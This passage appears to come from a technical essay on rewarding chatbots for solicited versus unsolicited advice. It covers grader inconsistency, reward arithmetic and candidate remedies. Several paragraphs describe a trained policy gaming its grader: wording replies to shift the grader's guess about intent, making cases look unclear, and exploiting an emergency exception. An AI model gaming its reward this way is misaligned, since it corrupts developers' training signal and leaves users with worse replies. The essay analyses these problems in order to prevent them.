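| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.1% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.7% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 47% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8% | 52% | 50% |

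As a grader, GPT-5.4 nano mostly treats hints as if the user hadn't asked for advice, while the Gemini models do so about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed its verdict least often between equivalent English rules, so a grader's consistency on clear wording doesn't show how it will treat hints.

The study has no human labels, and a Claude model wrote the rules and conversations. Only two of the 12 rules depend on whether the client asked for advice or declined it, so few of the 36 hints concern advice. A stronger model may also be more consistent. Han and Kim ran Claude Opus 5.5 for reference with some reasoning enabled, and it changed its verdict between conditional and exception versions in 0% of the invented Korean conversations with Korean rules and 2.2% with English rules. But a consistent grader can still guess wrongly about what a hint means.

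### How a wrong guess changes what the policy learns

The effect of these errors depends on how much is at stake in each direction. Suppose that, compared with a reply that contains no advice, advice benefits a user who wants it by b and costs a user who doesn't want it c. If the chance that the author of a particular message wants advice is p, then

average value of advising = p × b − (1 − p) × c

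This is above zero when p is greater than c ÷ (b + c). If unwanted advice is as bad as wanted advice is good, the chatbot should give advice when more than half of the people who send that message want it. If unwanted advice is three times as bad, the chatbot should give advice only when more than three-quarters want it.

In training, however, the reward depends on what the grader says. If q is how often the grader marks advice after this message as wanted, then

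average reward for advising = q × b − (1 − q) × c

Suppose b and c are both 1, 30% of the people who send a message want advice, and the grader labels advice as wanted 80% of the time. Advising then earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but its true value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training therefore makes the policy advise more, which leaves users worse off. If instead 70% want advice but the grader labels it as wanted only 20% of the time, advising earns −0.6 although its true value is 0.4. The policy then learns to withhold advice that most of those users want, which is over-suppression.

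More training won't correct either error, because the policy is doing what it is rewarded for. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements by the grader won't correct them either. If the grader labels advice "wanted" 80% of the time on a given case, the majority of several independent judgements will be "wanted" even more often.

Random errors are less harmful, but they still matter when the stakes are unequal. Suppose 80% of users want advice and a grader mislabels 10% of cases at random, so it labels advice as wanted 74% of the time. With equal stakes, these errors don't change whether advising is rewarded on average. But if wanted advice scores 1 and unwanted advice scores −3, advising is worthwhile only when more than 75% of users want it. Advising then has a true average value of 0.2 but earns an average reward of −0.04.

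A grader that always gives the most likely answer can also train the policy to withhold useful advice. Suppose a user complains about being fired and hasn't mentioned the deadline for an appeal. Only 30% of people who write such a message want advice, but it helps them four times as much as it bothers the others. If bothering one user counts as −1, the average value of advising is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5. A developer who chooses a grader by accuracy alone could still pick one that always answers "unwanted", because it is right about 70% of these users, even though it gives advising a reward of −1.

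It would be better for the grader to estimate the chance that the user wants advice and use that number in the formula. With an estimate of 30%, the formula would give the correct reward for advising, 0.5. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that among users for whom the grader estimates 30%, about 30% want advice. The developer could check this only by asking the users, since anyone else reading the conversations would also be guessing.

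The grader's guess should also not depend on the reply. If the grader reads the message and reply together, the policy can influence the guess by writing, "Since you're looking for a way forward, here are three options." That sentence could lead the grader to conclude that the user had asked for options. In GRPO, a reply that changed the guess this way would score higher than other replies to the same message, so training would reinforce such wording. The developer can prevent this by having the grader judge the user's intent once, before any reply exists, and applying that judgement to every reply to the message.

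### Comparing the remedies

In an invented set of 1,000 complaints, 300 users ask for advice outright, and 95% of them want it. Another 200 say they only want to vent, but 5% of them still want advice. The remaining 500 don't make their wishes clear, and 30% of them want advice. Wanted advice adds 1 point to the chatbot's score, and unwanted advice subtracts 1. Asking a user what they want before advising subtracts 0.1, and the user always answers honestly.

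| What the policy does | Asked for advice | Only wanted to vent | Unclear | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone | +270 | −180 | −200 | −110 |
| Advises everyone except those who decline | +270 | 0 | −200 | +70 |
| Advises only those who ask | +270 | 0 | 0 | +270 |
| Asks first only if unclear | +270 | 0 | +100 | +370 |
| Asks everyone first | +255 | −10 | +100 | +345 |

A grader that usually treats unclear users as wanting advice would train the policy towards the behaviour in the second row. The other results depend on the invented numbers. If 70% of the unclear group wanted advice, advising them would add 200 instead of subtracting 200, and a policy that advised only those who asked would do worse than one that advised everyone who hadn't declined.

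The developer could **treat advice as solicited only if the user plainly asks for it**, and penalise it otherwise. This is the easiest rule to audit, because anyone can check whether the user asked. It works well if few users hint at wanting advice, or if most who seem to hint want sympathy instead. However, it also penalises advice to users who want it but are too polite, upset or unsure to ask directly.

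A less strict version scores advice only when the user has clearly asked for it or clearly declined it. This trains the policy on the clear cases without teaching it to treat every hint as a refusal.

Han and Kim told their graders to use only what appeared in the conversation as evidence, but the graders still differed widely on hints. The study didn't include graders without this instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction reduced disagreement. Asking for a one-sentence reason before the verdict raised agreement between models from different companies from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones.

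Even a grader that followed the instruction perfectly would only judge whether the user literally asked for advice. It would correctly classify a user who hinted as not having asked, but the reward would still need a rule for how the policy should respond to the hint.

**Developers can create test users whose wishes are known.** They can write pairs of messages whose senders want different things, or simulate users with a hidden label, such as "wants suggestions", that the grader can read. Zhu and colleagues built similar simulated clients to test counsellors for smokers. They extracted 83 profiles from conversations between real smokers and a chatbot. Each profile lists a smoker's reasons to quit, obstacles and possible next steps, and a program controls which of these the simulated client can reveal at each stage.

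At first, the simulated client isn't ready to discuss next steps. It refuses if the counsellor asks too early and leaves if the counsellor keeps asking. If the counsellor tries to persuade it without permission, it refuses to cooperate or argues for continuing to smoke. Because the program records the client's stage at every turn, a developer could check whether a suggestion came too early without asking a grader to guess the client's readiness.

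But the program gets those stages from counselling theory and another model's labels of what the client says. The smokers whose conversations supplied the profiles never said when they would have welcomed suggestions. A single model, GPT-5.2, played the counsellors and the clients and labelled their behaviour, so the conversations and the labels could share errors.

Hidden labels also don't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues described, in which a policy learns a single standard for users whose messages don't reveal what they want. If a developer labels half of the simulated users who write "I don't know how to handle him any more" as wanting suggestions, but only 30% of real users who write that do, the developer has set q wrong even if the grader makes no errors. The labels are most useful when the wording makes the user's wishes clear, or when the chatbot can ask.

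**Unclear cases can be left unscored.** Han and Kim's graders could answer "not applicable", and a training grader could do the same whenever it is unclear if the user wanted advice. Every reply to that message would then get the same mark for advice, so the mark would not push GRPO toward replies with or without it. This prevents a wrong guess from directly training the policy.

The policy will still have to respond to such messages. If it originally advised 80% of the 500 unclear users and this didn't change, the total value in the example would be 270 − 160 = 110. Training on the clear cases could also change how the policy responds to unclear ones. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, a habit of boxing answers spread to requests for another format. If the reward includes human approval, that approval will determine what the policy learns to do in the unscored cases. A developer who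 leaves unclear cases out of training therefore still needs to test the policy on them.

The grader should also decide which cases are unclear before it sees the reply. Otherwise, if unwanted advice loses a point and unclear cases lose nothing, the policy could raise its reward by making a case look unclear.

**Reward asking first.** The chatbot could write, "Do you want to think through what to do about him, or would you rather just let it out?" If the question costs k and the user answers honestly, then

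average value of asking = p × b − k

Asking is better than giving no advice when k is less than p × b, and better than advising at once when k is less than (1 − p) × c. For the unclear group in the example, asking is worthwhile if k is less than 0.3. For people who have explicitly requested advice, k must be less than 0.05, because 95% of them want it.

Rewarding every question would be a mistake, because a policy could learn to ask everyone what they want, including someone who has just written "Please give me three things to try." In the table, these needless questions reduce the total value from 370 to 345. If each question lowered the value by 0.4, the total would be 45 for asking everyone and 220 for asking only the unclear group. Advising only the people who ask for advice would then be better, with a total of 270.

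This reward could start from one of Han and Kim's rules, which requires the counsellor to ask what the client wants from the conversation unless the client has already said. A developer could add that permission to give advice lasts for several turns, as it does in counselling, so the chatbot wouldn't need to ask before each suggestion.

A reward given only for asking whether the user wants advice doesn't measure whether the model uses the answer. Training would need at least one more exchange, in which a simulated user answers and the grader checks whether the next reply respects it. Real users may also ignore the question, say "I don't know" or accept advice out of politeness, which would make asking less useful.

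### Urgent advice that nobody requested

The calculations above assume that advice helps only people who want it, which isn't true in an emergency. Suppose a user vents about a terrible week at work and adds that everyone at home has had headaches since the boiler came on. The user may want only sympathy, but the chatbot should warn them about carbon monoxide without first asking whether they would like a suggestion. It should also tell them to get everyone into fresh air and urge them to call for help.

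A reward copied from a counselling code could penalise this reply. In the version Ali and colleagues used, a warning counts as a breach, and so does raising a concern without permission. Those rules suit conversations with a smoker who is deciding whether to quit, but a general chatbot also needs a rule for immediate danger.

The developer could have the grader check each message for signs of immediate danger before it considers what the user wants. If it found any, it would waive the penalty for unsolicited advice and deduct points from a reply that didn't mention the danger. The grader would still have to judge whether details such as headaches and a boiler suggest carbon monoxide poisoning, but when they do, it would not have to guess whether the user wanted advice.

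If the grader accepts weak evidence of danger, a policy might learn to exploit this exception by mentioning that stress can damage the heart and then recommending a doctor to everyone who complains about work. To test for this, the developer could remove the sentence about the headaches and check that the chatbot no longer gives urgent advice. The developer could also replace it with a harmless detail, such as a headache after a late night, to see whether the chatbot responds to the danger or only to the word "headache".
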